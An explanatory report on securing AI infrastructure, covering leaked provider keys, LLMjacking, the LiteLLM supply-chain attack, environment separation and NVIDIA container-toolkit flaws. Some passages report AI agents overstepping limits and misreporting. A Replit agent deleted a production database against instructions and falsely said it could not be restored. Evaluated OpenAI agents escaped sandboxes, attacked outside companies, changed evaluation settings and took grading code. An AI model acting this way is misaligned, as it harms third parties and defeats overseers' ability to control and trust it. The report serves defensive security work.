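Another option is an AI gateway, which keeps the provider's key away from the applications. Each application gets a virtual key, which works only at the gateway and can have its own spending limit.

Without a gateway, a company with ten applications that each use three model providers may have thirty copies of provider keys, and an intruder in one application gets three of them. With a gateway, the same intruder gets one virtual key, which the company can cancel without disturbing the other nine applications. However, an intruder in the gateway can get all three provider keys and every virtual key, and can read the prompts of all ten applications. A gateway therefore improves security only if the company protects it much better than an ordinary application.

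*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the cloud-security vendor Wiz found 3,074 instances of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, on the public internet. Of these, 294 accepted the example administrator key from LiteLLM's setup guide. Of those 294, 191 had no key at all and would have accepted anything, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026). An administrator can read every provider key stored on the gateway, and in Wiz's tests could also obtain the cloud credentials of the machine it ran on.

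LiteLLM's security policy excludes attacks that depend on such setup mistakes, much as Anyscale did for Ray. Wiz scanned again in August and found more than 85,000 instances, but judged most to be test systems or decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers. The share of real gateways that still accept the example key is therefore unknown.

### Three compromises that Microsoft investigated

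In August 2026 Microsoft described break-ins to a LiteLLM gateway and two other kinds of AI software. It had high confidence that the attackers probably entered each through an interface exposed to the internet.

At the LiteLLM gateway, the attackers ran a script that read the environment of the gateway's process and collected provider keys, the administrator's master key, passwords and the connection string for the gateway's database. They used that string to copy the tables that held model settings and virtual keys. They also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency and installed their own login key so they could return.

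The second victim ran RAGFlow, which lets models search a company's documents. The attackers changed the code that handles model settings so that it sent them a copy of every provider key a user entered. A user who replaced a stolen key through the same settings page would have given them the new one too. Microsoft saw no mining in this case.

Kestra, the third target, runs automated workflows. The owner had given its container access to the control interface of Docker, the software that managed all the containers on the machine. This access put secrets at risk that Kestra never used, because the attackers could read the environment variables of the other containers. They then installed mining software.

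Microsoft recommends that companies protect gateways as strictly as their most sensitive stores of secrets. Its main recommendations are as follows.

- Install updates promptly, require a login everywhere and keep management interfaces off the internet.
- Give each team a virtual key with a spending limit, and never share the master key.
- Move provider keys from environment variables to a secret manager, and replace every key that a compromised gateway could have exposed.
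- Limit the gateway's permissions in its own database.
- Allow outgoing connections only to the model providers and other services it needs.

A secret manager would have defeated the script that searched LiteLLM's environment, but an attacker who adapted the script could have used the gateway's identity to request the keys from the manager. Limiting outgoing connections addresses this better, because stolen keys are no use until they reach the attacker. Microsoft sells security software that detects the behaviour it describes. The three cases show that criminals were already collecting AI keys from inside running software, but they can't show how common such attacks are.

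### From one unrevoked key to a malicious release

LiteLLM's developers lost control of their software in October 2026. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that the team published by mistake in May. The file contained the master key to a tool that LiteLLM uses to run AI agents. The team noticed the mistake and removed the file, but did not revoke the key.

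According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), an attacker used the key on 10 October to take a GitHub token from the tool. The agents needed the token only to propose code changes, but it gave full control over all the organisation's projects. The attacker then used it to steal two engineers' tokens. Publishing a release normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, so the attacker could do both with the stolen tokens.

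The malicious LiteLLM version, 1.107.0, appeared on 21 October and stayed on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, for just under two hours. It ran whenever any Python program started on an affected machine. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists what it collected, including environment variables, cloud credentials, saved browser passwords and the provider keys in LiteLLM's database. On cloud machines it also requested the machine's temporary credentials from the metadata service, so it could steal a workload's current token even if the workload had no permanent keys.

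Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the compromised release. This probably far exceeds the number of victims, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. About four and a half hours after the release, the attacker was testing which models stolen AWS credentials could access. A one-hour token from the first infected machines would probably have expired by then, but a permanent key would still have worked.

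Ofonagoro (2026) reported in August, in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, that earlier malicious releases of LiteLLM might have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations.

### The October 2026 attacks on AI developer platforms

In October, attackers targeted the platforms where developers host applications and store their keys. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine that disclosed incidents that month: Fireworks AI (which had two), Andromeda, Zeabur, Lightning AI, OpenCode, Railway, Warp, CommandCode and Northflank. By 3 November, the list also included NVIDIA's Brev, Trigger.dev and Chainstack.

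Read and McCarthy of Wiz found no single flaw or supplier behind the attacks. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning blamed stolen credentials, while Warp blamed an outside vendor and OpenCode blamed an old system. The attackers repeatedly looked for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models. Three of the companies reported signs that the attackers had used groups of AI agents.

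*Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed account by Railway, which hosts applications for developers, of an attack on its systems. On 20 October, an attacker used an unknown flaw to read files on a server where several customers' builds ran side by side. One file contained a credential that Railway's build servers used to upload finished images. Railway had meant the credential only for build work, but an internal scheduling system treated anyone who held it as a trusted client. The attacker used that system to read records of other builds, including secrets that customers had passed to them, and could then download a copy of Railway's internal source code.

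Railway's engineers got an alert about six and a half hours after the break-in and replaced the credential that evening, but the attacker already had the code. According to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*, the attacker found a badly configured login mechanism in the code and used it to obtain temporary cloud credentials. Those credentials gave access to a database of customers' encrypted environment variables and to the means of decrypting them. Railway removed the attacker on the morning of 21 October. It estimates that the attacker decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000, and that stolen keys led to about $740,000 in unauthorised AI charges. It promised to cover whatever the providers do not refund.

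Railway had encrypted its customers' secrets, but the attacker could reach both the encrypted data and the means to decrypt it. The cloud credentials that the attacker obtained were temporary, which did not help because the attacker needed only hours. A narrower check at the scheduling system would have blocked an early step of the attack.

Zeabur, a smaller platform, failed at more basic precautions. Heaton (2026) reports in *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* that its administrator tokens had no expiry date and that nobody had changed them since January 2024. The company had replaced other credentials after a breach in August but missed these. In October an attacker read about 3.2 million environment-variable records from 321,810 accounts, and Zeabur is now closing. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that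 the breach may have exposed the provider keys of 1.4% of users at OpenCode, which makes a coding agent.

### What happened to one stolen key

Read and McCarthy traced two companies' keys to one of these breaches and followed how they were used. Someone first tested both keys within 30 minutes of the reported theft, during a one-minute sweep over keys from several organisations. The test failed with Claude Fable 5.1, then succeeded with Claude Opus 5.5. For the next few days, a small program used each key to call models between 14 and 120 times a day, apparently to check that the key still worked.

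In one incident, called Case A, the attackers began using the key heavily four days after they first tested it. They first checked which models the key gave them access to and how much they could use. Over the next thirty hours they made about 800,000 calls to AWS's Bedrock, more than seven a second, and about 90% succeeded. The key's permissions let them spread calls across regions worldwide, so rate limits blocked only about 6% of the calls. The calls stopped when the key was disabled or replaced.

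Before the heavy use began, activity on the two keys was almost identical, with calls about a minute apart, so one operator was probably checking both. That doesn't establish that one group broke into all twelve platforms. Wiz chose the cases as examples, and most stolen keys may never get this much use. But the owner in Case A had four days when replacing the key would have prevented nearly all the abuse. The available warning was a small number of calls from unfamiliar home internet addresses.

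### Who buys the access, and what it costs the victim

Thieves can sell model access instead of using it. Unit 42 describes "transfer stations", services that resell access to leading models at a fraction of the official price, often through Chinese online marketplaces. Some operators use stolen keys. A station forwards each customer's request to the real provider using one of its keys, and the provider bills the key's owner. Some customers are developers who want cheap access or live where the provider doesn't sell. Others may be collecting a strong model's answers to train a weaker one, a practice called distillation. Railway believes this market motivated the attack on it, though it hasn't shown where the stolen keys went.

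Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases that its incident-response business, Mandiant, handled in 2026. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million in total at some organisations. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that one reseller shifted almost $1 million in costs to a single victim while charging its own customers about $60 a month for unlimited use. In several cases the victim had never switched on the cloud's model service, and the attackers switched it on themselves.

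Companies tend to hire incident responders when the damage is serious, so these amounts describe bad cases, not typical ones. Google owns both Mandiant and Wiz, so Mandiant's figures and Case A are not independent evidence of the problem's size. Unit 42, which competes with both, has also handled cases with nearly $1 million in charges.

At Mandiant's figure of $100,000 a day, a thief would spend about $4,170 an hour, or $125,000 over thirty hours, the length of the heavy use in Case A. A fifteen-minute token that the thief can't renew limits the loss to about $1,040. The table also includes a spending cap that blocks further calls after $500 in any 24 hours, which the thief would reach in about seven minutes at this rate.

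| What the thief has | Loss without a cap | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent key for thirty hours | $125,000 | $1,000 |
| One fifteen-minute token | $1,040 | $500 |
| Control of the workload for thirty hours, with new tokens on request | $125,000 | $1,000 |

These sums are only illustrative, because they combine a rate and a duration from different victims. They show that the token's short life saves nothing if the thief can keep requesting new ones, while the cap limits the bill in all three cases. The cap limits only spending, so either kind of thief could still copy private data within a few minutes if the token allowed it.

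A cap works this way only if the provider or gateway refuses calls once spending reaches the limit. Many billing alerts only send an email, and cost data can arrive hours late. According to Unit 42, many providers set no limit by default, to avoid interrupting customers' work. Attackers with an administrator's account can remove limits, and in one of Mandiant's cases an attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to avoid controls. The cap therefore has to cover the whole account or project, and the workload's identity must not be able to change it.

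Unit 42 also recommends that companies restrict each key to requests from their own network where the provider allows this, so that a transfer station could not use a stolen copy. It recommends combining a gateway with verified machine identities, and its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells both.

A spending cap has to be higher than the owner's normal spending. A company that spends $20,000 a day on models can't protect itself with one $500 cap, but it can give each application its own key, with a cap slightly above that application's usual cost. Separate keys also limit the disruption from a theft, because a thief who uses up one key's cap stops only the application that uses that key.

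## Separating development, research, evaluation and production

Giving each application its own key limits the damage from a stolen key. Companies can also limit damage by separating whole environments, which are sets of machines, data and identities kept for one purpose. Engineers write and test software in development, and researchers train and modify models in research. In evaluation, staff test candidate models, often by letting them run code or use tools. Production serves customers. The other environments change constantly and run a lot of unreviewed code, so a company should expect to lose control of a machine there sooner or later. Separation can keep the damage from spreading to production models and customers' data.

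### What separation consists of

Naming a folder "production" and telling researchers to stay out of it achieves little if everyone's credentials give access to it. Effective separation covers everything in the following table.

| What differs | How it usually works | What can happen if environments share it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | Each environment has its own AWS account, Google Cloud project or Azure subscription | An administrator of development also administers production |
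| Identities | Service accounts and roles have permissions in one environment only | A token from a notebook works on customers' data |
| Network | Development machines have no route to production databases or model servers | An intruder on a test machine can attack production services directly |
| Keys | Each environment has its own passwords, provider keys and encryption keys | One leak exposes both environments, and replacing the key interrupts both |
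| Data | Invented, masked or sampled records replace customers' records outside production | A break-in to a test machine becomes a theft of customer data |

Separate cloud accounts usually provide most of the isolation between environments, because a cloud refuses requests from another account unless someone has written a rule to allow them. Within a single account, administrators have to write the restrictions themselves, and broad default roles tend to grant access across environments anyway. Build systems and monitoring tools are a common weak point because they often have credentials for every environment, so an intruder who takes one over can reach all of them.

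### How a model reaches production

A controlled promotion path moves finished models from research to production without giving researchers write access to production.

1. A training job saves a candidate model in the research account, with a record of the code, data and settings that produced it.
2. A promotion service outside the research account copies the candidate to a holding area that researchers can't change. It calculates the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
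3. The service checks that the file contains only weights and no executable code, and evaluation jobs test the copy.
4. Someone who did not train the model reviews the results and approves that hash.
5. The service signs the hash and copies the file to the production bucket.
6. The model servers, which can read the production bucket but not write to it, check the signature before they load the file.

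The service has to copy the file before anyone tests it. Otherwise an intruder could swap the file after the test, as in Hadad's attack on Vertex AI. The approval can't be trusted if an attacker has stolen the approvers' credentials, as happened in the LiteLLM case.

These checks also can't find a behaviour that the evaluation doesn't test for. An intruder who can change the training data or code may be able to produce a harmful model that passes every step.

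### Why researchers want shared access

Researchers have good reasons to resist these boundaries. A model that does well on invented conversations may fail on real ones, because users misspell words, switch languages and paste in entire documents. Masking names and numbers in real conversations can remove the detail that caused a failure. A researcher needs a production model's exact weights, and usually the conversation, to find out why it gave a bad answer. Making a separate copy of 500 terabytes of training data also takes nearly five days over a connection of ten gigabits per second.

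The cost of GPUs is another argument for sharing. Suppose a company has 100 servers with eight GPUs each, and its customers need 70 of them by day but only 30 at night. If research and production share the servers, researchers can use the spare 40 overnight. If the company reserves 70 for production, those 40 sit idle for twelve hours, which wastes about $10,000 a day at 2026 H100 rental prices.

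Approvals cause delay too. A researcher who tries several ideas a day can't wait a day for permission to read each dataset. People who are kept waiting too long tend to copy the data somewhere more convenient but unprotected, so a very strict rule can leave the data less safe than a moderate one.

Separation can also erode without anyone deciding to give it up. A researcher builds a demonstration in a notebook, colleagues come to rely on it, and eventually the company connects it to a product. The notebook is now part of production, but it still has a researcher's broad permissions and runs code that nobody has reviewed.

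Most of these arguments support sharing hardware and data, which doesn't require sharing credentials. One scheduler can place research jobs and production servers on the same pool of machines under different service accounts. The operator then has to trust the isolation between jobs or clear each machine before it changes use. Researchers who need real conversations can work in an environment with production's protections, where a job can read the data but can't send it elsewhere. This slows debugging, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the data. A start-up that has no customers yet and publishes its weights has little to protect this way.

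### One leaked storage key, traced twice

Suppose a company keeps its experiments and its production model in different folders of one storage bucket. The researchers' notebooks and the production servers use the same permanent key, which can read and write the entire bucket.

1. A researcher prints a notebook's settings while debugging, then publishes the notebook with the key still in the output.
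2. A thief's script finds the key, perhaps within minutes.
3. The thief lists the bucket's contents and copies the production model, which takes about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second.
4. The thief can also replace the model with an altered one, which each production server will load when it next restarts.
5. The company learns of the leak but can't simply revoke the key, because its production servers need it to load the model. The thief keeps access while engineers give every server a new one.

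Now suppose the company has separate accounts and the promotion path described above. The researcher makes the same mistake, but the leaked key works only in the research account. The production servers use short-lived tokens that can only read the production bucket.

| With the leaked key | One key for everything | Separate accounts, read-only promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Can the thief copy research data? | Yes | Yes |
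| Can the thief copy the production model? | Yes | Only if a copy remains in research |
| Can the thief replace the production model? | Yes | No |
| Can the thief tamper with the next candidate? | Yes | Yes, but the result must pass tests and approval |
| Can the company revoke the key at once? | Not without disrupting production | Yes |

The researchers trained the production model in their own account, so the original weights file may still be there after promotion. If it is, a thief can steal the same weights without access to production. This kind of separation therefore protects a model from tampering better than it protects the weights from theft. A company whose weights are its main asset has to guard the research account about as closely as production, or move finished models out of it.

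### A test key and a stolen login

In November 2025 an attacker took over much of an unnamed company's AWS account using credentials that the company had created for testing. Brucato and Clark (2026) describe the attack in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, written for Sysdig, which sells cloud security. The victim had left the credentials in public storage buckets alongside documents for its AI models to search. The buckets had names typical of AI tools, which the attacker was searching for.

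The test identity could read from most services in the account and change the code of Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on request. One of these functions ran with administrator rights, so the attacker altered it to create a new key for an administrator. The attacker went from stolen test credentials to administrator access in eight minutes. Brucato and Clark believe a language model wrote much of the attacker's code, partly because one script tried to download a project that doesn't exist.

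The attacker reportedly used 19 identities. Fourteen were separate sessions under only six roles, and the other five were user accounts, including one the attacker created. The attacker used this access to collect stored secrets, logs and internal files and to call several models through Amazon Bedrock. The attacker also started a GPU machine that cost $32.77 an hour but shut it down after five minutes.

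The company had not separated its test identity from the administrators and internal data in the same account. If it had run its tests in a separate account, the same leak would probably have exposed only test functions and test data. The attacker tried to enter the organisation's management account but failed because the role they requested doesn't exist in accounts of that kind.

Brucato and Clark recommend limiting who can change each function, and they suggest a simple way to promote code to production. AWS can keep every version of a function unchanged and use a label to mark the live one, so an intruder who wants to change the live code has to add a version and also move the label. This adds protection only if no single identity can do both. Brucato and Clark also point out that an organisation can forbid particular models or machine types across an entire account, whatever permissions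 its users have. A company could use this to keep large GPU machines out of a development account that doesn't need them.

A case from Singapore is closer to a controlled comparison, because one intruder used the same stolen login to try similar actions in two environments. Blackpanda's *LLMjacking* (2026) describes a logistics group with hundreds of cloud projects under one corporate account. In June 2026 an attacker avoided the login check by reusing an employee's live session, which malware had probably copied from the employee's device.

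The attacker created access keys, service accounts and a very large virtual machine in a development project where the employee had administrative rights. In production, the attacker tried to start an identical machine, change the access policy and list the accounts. Every attempt failed because the employee could only view resources and billing there.

The employee used the same identity in both environments, but narrower permissions in production prevented changes there. Viewing rights could still have exposed some information, though Blackpanda found no evidence of stolen data. In development, the group had also let users freely create permanent keys and give machines public addresses, and a wide set of administrators could rewrite access policy unchecked. The large machine ran for about nine hours but never received any software.

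Blackpanda sells incident response and published the case as marketing, with prices, so it had a reason to choose a case with a clear lesson. The refused requests are still good evidence because they show that the same login worked in one environment and then failed in the other.

### The coding agent that deleted a production database

Development access can cause as much damage without an intruder. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts its users' applications. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it ran commands that deleted the production database, which contained records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent replied that the database could not be restored, but the restore worked when Lemkin tried it.

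The agent was working in development but could write to the production database, and Lemkin's written instruction was the only barrier. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. He also promised staging environments, where users can try a change before releasing it, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

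With separate databases, the same commands would have deleted test records. But an application's owner still has to apply some database changes to production, so the separation protects production data only if the agent can't apply those changes without a person's approval.

### Fireworks AI and the data its customers shared

Fireworks AI, which runs open models for more than 10,000 customers, had two break-ins in October 2026. On 6 October it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the attacker reached environment variables in evaluation jobs, including keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. An evaluation job may well need a key, for example to have another provider's model grade the answers. But customers who used a separate evaluation key with a low spending cap would have lost much less than those who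 reused a production key.

Fireworks first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. On 9 November it reported that the attacker had reached datasets and incomplete models in a limited set of accounts. It has not explained how the attacker got the internal credentials.

The second intrusion started at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. According to Greig, attackers attacked the provider on 23 October and used it the next day to reach those machines and run an unauthorised workload, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

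Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) reports that Fireworks found no effect on its inference service or its main training product. If this is right, the boundary around those services held. It didn't protect all customer data, because some of that data was on the development machines or accessible from them.

Three customers (Uber, Cursor and Notion) have described their losses. As David points out, nobody has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three.

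Uber told California's attorney general that someone had reached its data with credentials compromised at a service provider, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, identifies the provider as Fireworks. The attacker used the provider's valid credentials to read files in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the provider, and David reports that Uber's alerts never went off. Arghire (2026), in *Uber Data Breach Impacts 150,000 People*, lists names, addresses and driver's licence numbers among the stolen data. Lilly (2026), in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, puts the number affected at more than 149,000.

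Uber had given its provider a dedicated environment, but it contained real licences, and one valid credential was enough to read them. The attacker used the credential on 7 October, a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse. Uber heard from the provider on 9 October and then cut the connection. A warning on 6 October might have given Uber time to revoke the credential.

**Cursor.** The attacker obtained a key that Cursor, which makes a coding editor, had issued to Fireworks. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the key opened a read-only storage bucket of coding-agent traces, which are records of what an agent and its user did. Cursor had permission to train on these traces, which came from fewer than 0.05% of the users who had not turned on Privacy Mode. A few traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.

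The attacker used those credentials to enter some of Cursor's business software and copy archived source code, customer support data and more credentials. On 29 October the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to place malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server that delivers extensions to Cursor's users. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one.

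Making the bucket read-only stopped the attacker from changing the traces but did not protect the credentials inside them. Research data had not been separated from working credentials. Cursor's own application was better protected because the company releases it from a separate code-hosting system, which the attacker never reached.

An extension server that delivers software to users is in practice part of production, although Cursor lists its production systems as unaffected. Open VSX, the original source of the extensions, never contained the malicious copies, so a promotion path that compared each file with that source before delivery would probably have blocked them. Cursor has since removed Fireworks' access, started scanning more of its data for secrets and, where possible, restricted credentials to the networks where it expects to use them.

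**Notion**, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open models and to sort users' AI chats by topic or type for a feature called Insights. In its advisory, Notion (2026) says that Fireworks first told it on 2 November about a small set of stolen data. The set contained synthetic test data and no customer chats, so the theft did not harm customers. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks on 4 November.

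Two days later Fireworks warned Notion that the attackers might have taken customer data as well. The final set included chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Notion had removed the labels connecting most of them to a person or company, but users may have pasted passwords or other private details into the text. Deleting the data couldn't remove copies the attackers already had. Giving the outside company synthetic chats instead of real ones would have exposed nobody, but synthetic chats can't show customers how they actually use AI, which was the purpose of Insights.

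### Evaluation environments

An evaluation environment has to keep outsiders out and contain the model being tested, especially if the model can run code. The correct answers and the grading software belong on machines that the model can't reach. Credentials in the environment should not work anywhere else.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents crossed from a research environment into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the agents were known to be OpenAI's, reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence of changes to public models or datasets.

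Hugging Face had not adequately separated the machines that process strangers' datasets from the credentials that control its clusters. After the compromise, it rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and introduced stricter rules about what may run in a cluster (admission controls). It also changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

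OpenAI's sandboxes shared a package server, which let the agents reach the internet and one another. The independent evaluator METR found in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI, five of the agents it was testing also ran commands on its research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

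The agents also broke into software that a customer was running on Modal Labs, a cloud platform for AI workloads. Modal's chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that the customer's code had a security gap and that the breach involved no flaw in Modal's own systems.

Smaller operators have had similar failures. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) says that unauthorised access to one of the company's internal tools came from a security researcher whose AI agent had escaped its testing environment. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October 2026, after finding that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

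## Giving a container or virtual machine access to an accelerator

When research jobs and production servers share a pool of machines, how well they are isolated from each other depends partly on how each machine connects a job to a GPU. A container gets device files that let its programs send commands to the host's GPU driver, which all containers on that host share. A virtual machine can instead get a whole GPU by passthrough, which gives it direct and exclusive use of the device, and it runs its own copy of the driver.

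An attacker in a container can reach the host through a flaw in the shared driver, the shared kernel or the software that sets up containers. A customer attacking from a virtual machine usually has root access inside it already, so they gain little from flaws in its driver. To reach the host, they have to break the hypervisor, the IOMMU (the hardware filter on the GPU's access to memory) or the hardware itself.

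### What happens when a container asks for a GPU

Suppose a researcher submits a fine-tuning job to Kubernetes and asks for one NVIDIA GPU.

1. Kubernetes keeps a count of the free GPUs on each node. It picks a node and reserves one.
2. The node downloads the researcher's image, and a program called the container runtime starts to build the container.
3. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which adds GPU support to the runtime, launches a helper program on the host.
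4. The helper adds device files to the container. Some represent the reserved GPU and others the driver's general controls. It also adds the driver's libraries from the host, because these have to match the driver in the host's kernel.
5. The runtime applies the remaining restrictions and starts the researcher's program, which opens the device files and sends commands to the driver.

The kernel blocks access to any device file that isn't on the container's list, so a job assigned GPU 3 can't open GPU 4. But jobs on both GPUs send their commands to the same driver, which has to keep track of what belongs to each job.

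The third and fourth steps are the vulnerable ones because the helper has root access on the host while it works with files and settings from an image that the customer built. According to Wiz, it does this before the main restrictions on the container take effect. If the customer can use the image to misdirect the helper, they gain the helper's access to the host.

### Four flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

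Researchers have found several ways to do this since 2024. Severity scores in the table run from 0 to 10. The GPU Operator is NVIDIA's software for installing drivers and the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster.

| Flaw | Score | Toolkit versions affected | GPU Operator versions affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1 | Up to 24.6.1 | 1.16.2, which was incomplete |
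| CVE-2025-23359 | 8.3 | Up to 1.17.3 | Up to 24.9.1 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7 | Up to 25.3.0 or 25.3.1 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | 8.5 | Up to 1.19.0 | Up to 26.3.1 | 1.19.1 |

**CVE-2024-0132** is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Some images carry extra libraries so that programs written for a newer version of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, can run on an older driver. The toolkit looked for these libraries in the image and later attached them where programs expect them. It checked the file paths only at the start, so a malicious image could change where a path led before the toolkit used it.

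An attacker could use the flaw to attach the host's entire file system to a container. The attacker could read those files but not change them. However, they could also reach the service that starts containers on the host and use it to start a new one with full control of the machine. Wiz, which found the flaw, identified several cloud providers where the attack worked. In some cases, an attacker could take over a Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers.

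The flaw was present in the toolkit's default configuration, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-0132 Detail*. CSA Singapore urged users to update immediately in *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024). AWS released new machine images for its managed Kubernetes service and for Bottlerocket, its operating system for containers, according to Wiz (2024). The nodes in AWS's Kubernetes service are normally virtual machines that each belong to one customer, so an attacker who broke out of a container there would still have had to get past the hypervisor to reach other customers.

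**CVE-2025-23359.** NVIDIA's first repair made the toolkit refuse certain links that point from one file location to another. Yupeng (2025) explains in *CVE-2025-23359* that an attacker could get around this check by changing storage shared between containers at the right moment. Yupeng credits the discovery to Lei Wang, also of Huawei. The security vendor Trend Micro reports in *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* that it found the same gap while reviewing the repair in October 2024.

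NVIDIA disclosed the second flaw on 12 February 2025. By then, operators who had updated promptly in September 2024 had been exposed for more than four months to a flaw they probably thought they had fixed. This time NVIDIA turned the feature off by default instead of adding another check. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), NVIDIA's entry in the public register of flaws, warns that some applications may depend on the old behaviour. Operators can turn the feature back on, but this removes the protection.

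**CVE-2025-23266** arose because one of the toolkit's helpers, which ran as root on the host, inherited environment variables that an image had set for the programs in its container. Some of these variables tell Linux which libraries to load when a program starts, so an image could make the helper run an attacker's code. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that this took only three lines in a Dockerfile.

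Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July. Operators who couldn't install the new version could switch off the faulty helper. Wiz and NVIDIA disagree slightly about which versions of the GPU Operator had the flaw. The last affected version is 25.3.0 according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) and 25.3.1 according to Wiz.

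All three flaws came from support for images built for a newer CUDA. The Container Device Interface (CDI) already offered another way to add a GPU to a container. With CDI, the hardware vendor supplies a list of the devices and libraries that a container needs, and the container software attaches them itself. Operators who used CDI avoided the first two flaws but not the third. In toolkit versions before 1.17.5, they were the only ones exposed to it.

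Version 1.18.0 of the NVIDIA Container Toolkit made a CDI-based mode the default, according to ThreatCluster's *SUSE and openSUSE Release Critical nvidia-container-toolkit Update*. But on 1 July 2026 NVIDIA published another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, CVE-2026-24260, which could let an attacker run code with higher privileges. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* page lists no suitable workaround, so operators have to install version 1.19.1.

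OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) recorded no known attacks using this flaw by 13 November 2026, and the register entries for the two 2025 flaws showed none when US officials assessed them soon after publication. This is less reassuring than it would be for a flaw in, say, a web browser, because a customer who breaks out of a container does so inside the provider's machine, where only the provider could notice.

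Wiz, which sells tools for finding vulnerable machines, advises operators to start by patching hosts that run images from untrusted sources, even if those hosts can't be reached from the internet. The malicious code arrives inside the image, so a firewall doesn't stop it. Tests of GPU clouds in 2026 still found clusters running a toolkit version without the 2025 patch.

### Flaws in the driver itself

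Replacing the toolkit would still leave the shared driver, in which NVIDIA regularly fixes flaws. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24194* (2026) describes a typical one, in which the part of the driver inside the Linux kernel mishandled permissions and could let a user gain more of them. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that an update earlier in 2026 fixed 14 flaws, the most severe of which scored 8.8.

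Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counts 114 flaws in NVIDIA's bulletin of 30 September 2026, 98 of them in the display driver, which AI workloads also use. NVIDIA rated 63 of those 98 as high severity. The total covers Windows as well as Linux, and an attacker in a container could probably reach only some of the flaws, but one would be enough. Operators also have a reason to delay the update, because they have to stop every GPU job on a host to replace its driver.

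In late November 2026, an attacker breached NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, through a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver. The company disclosed the breach on 6 December, and KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) summarizes what it has described so far. The first known intrusion was at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. The attacker used the flaw to get into a container. Malicious code later turned up on some hypervisors, and customers' virtual machines on an affected hypervisor then exchanged data with an outside address.

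NHN Cloud has not named the flaw or explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. A driver flaw alone could have been enough if the containers ran directly on the hosts, but if they ran inside virtual machines, the attacker must also have used something else. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) reports that the company disabled the API of a compromised management tool and revoked privileges it believes had leaked, so stolen credentials are a plausible second step.

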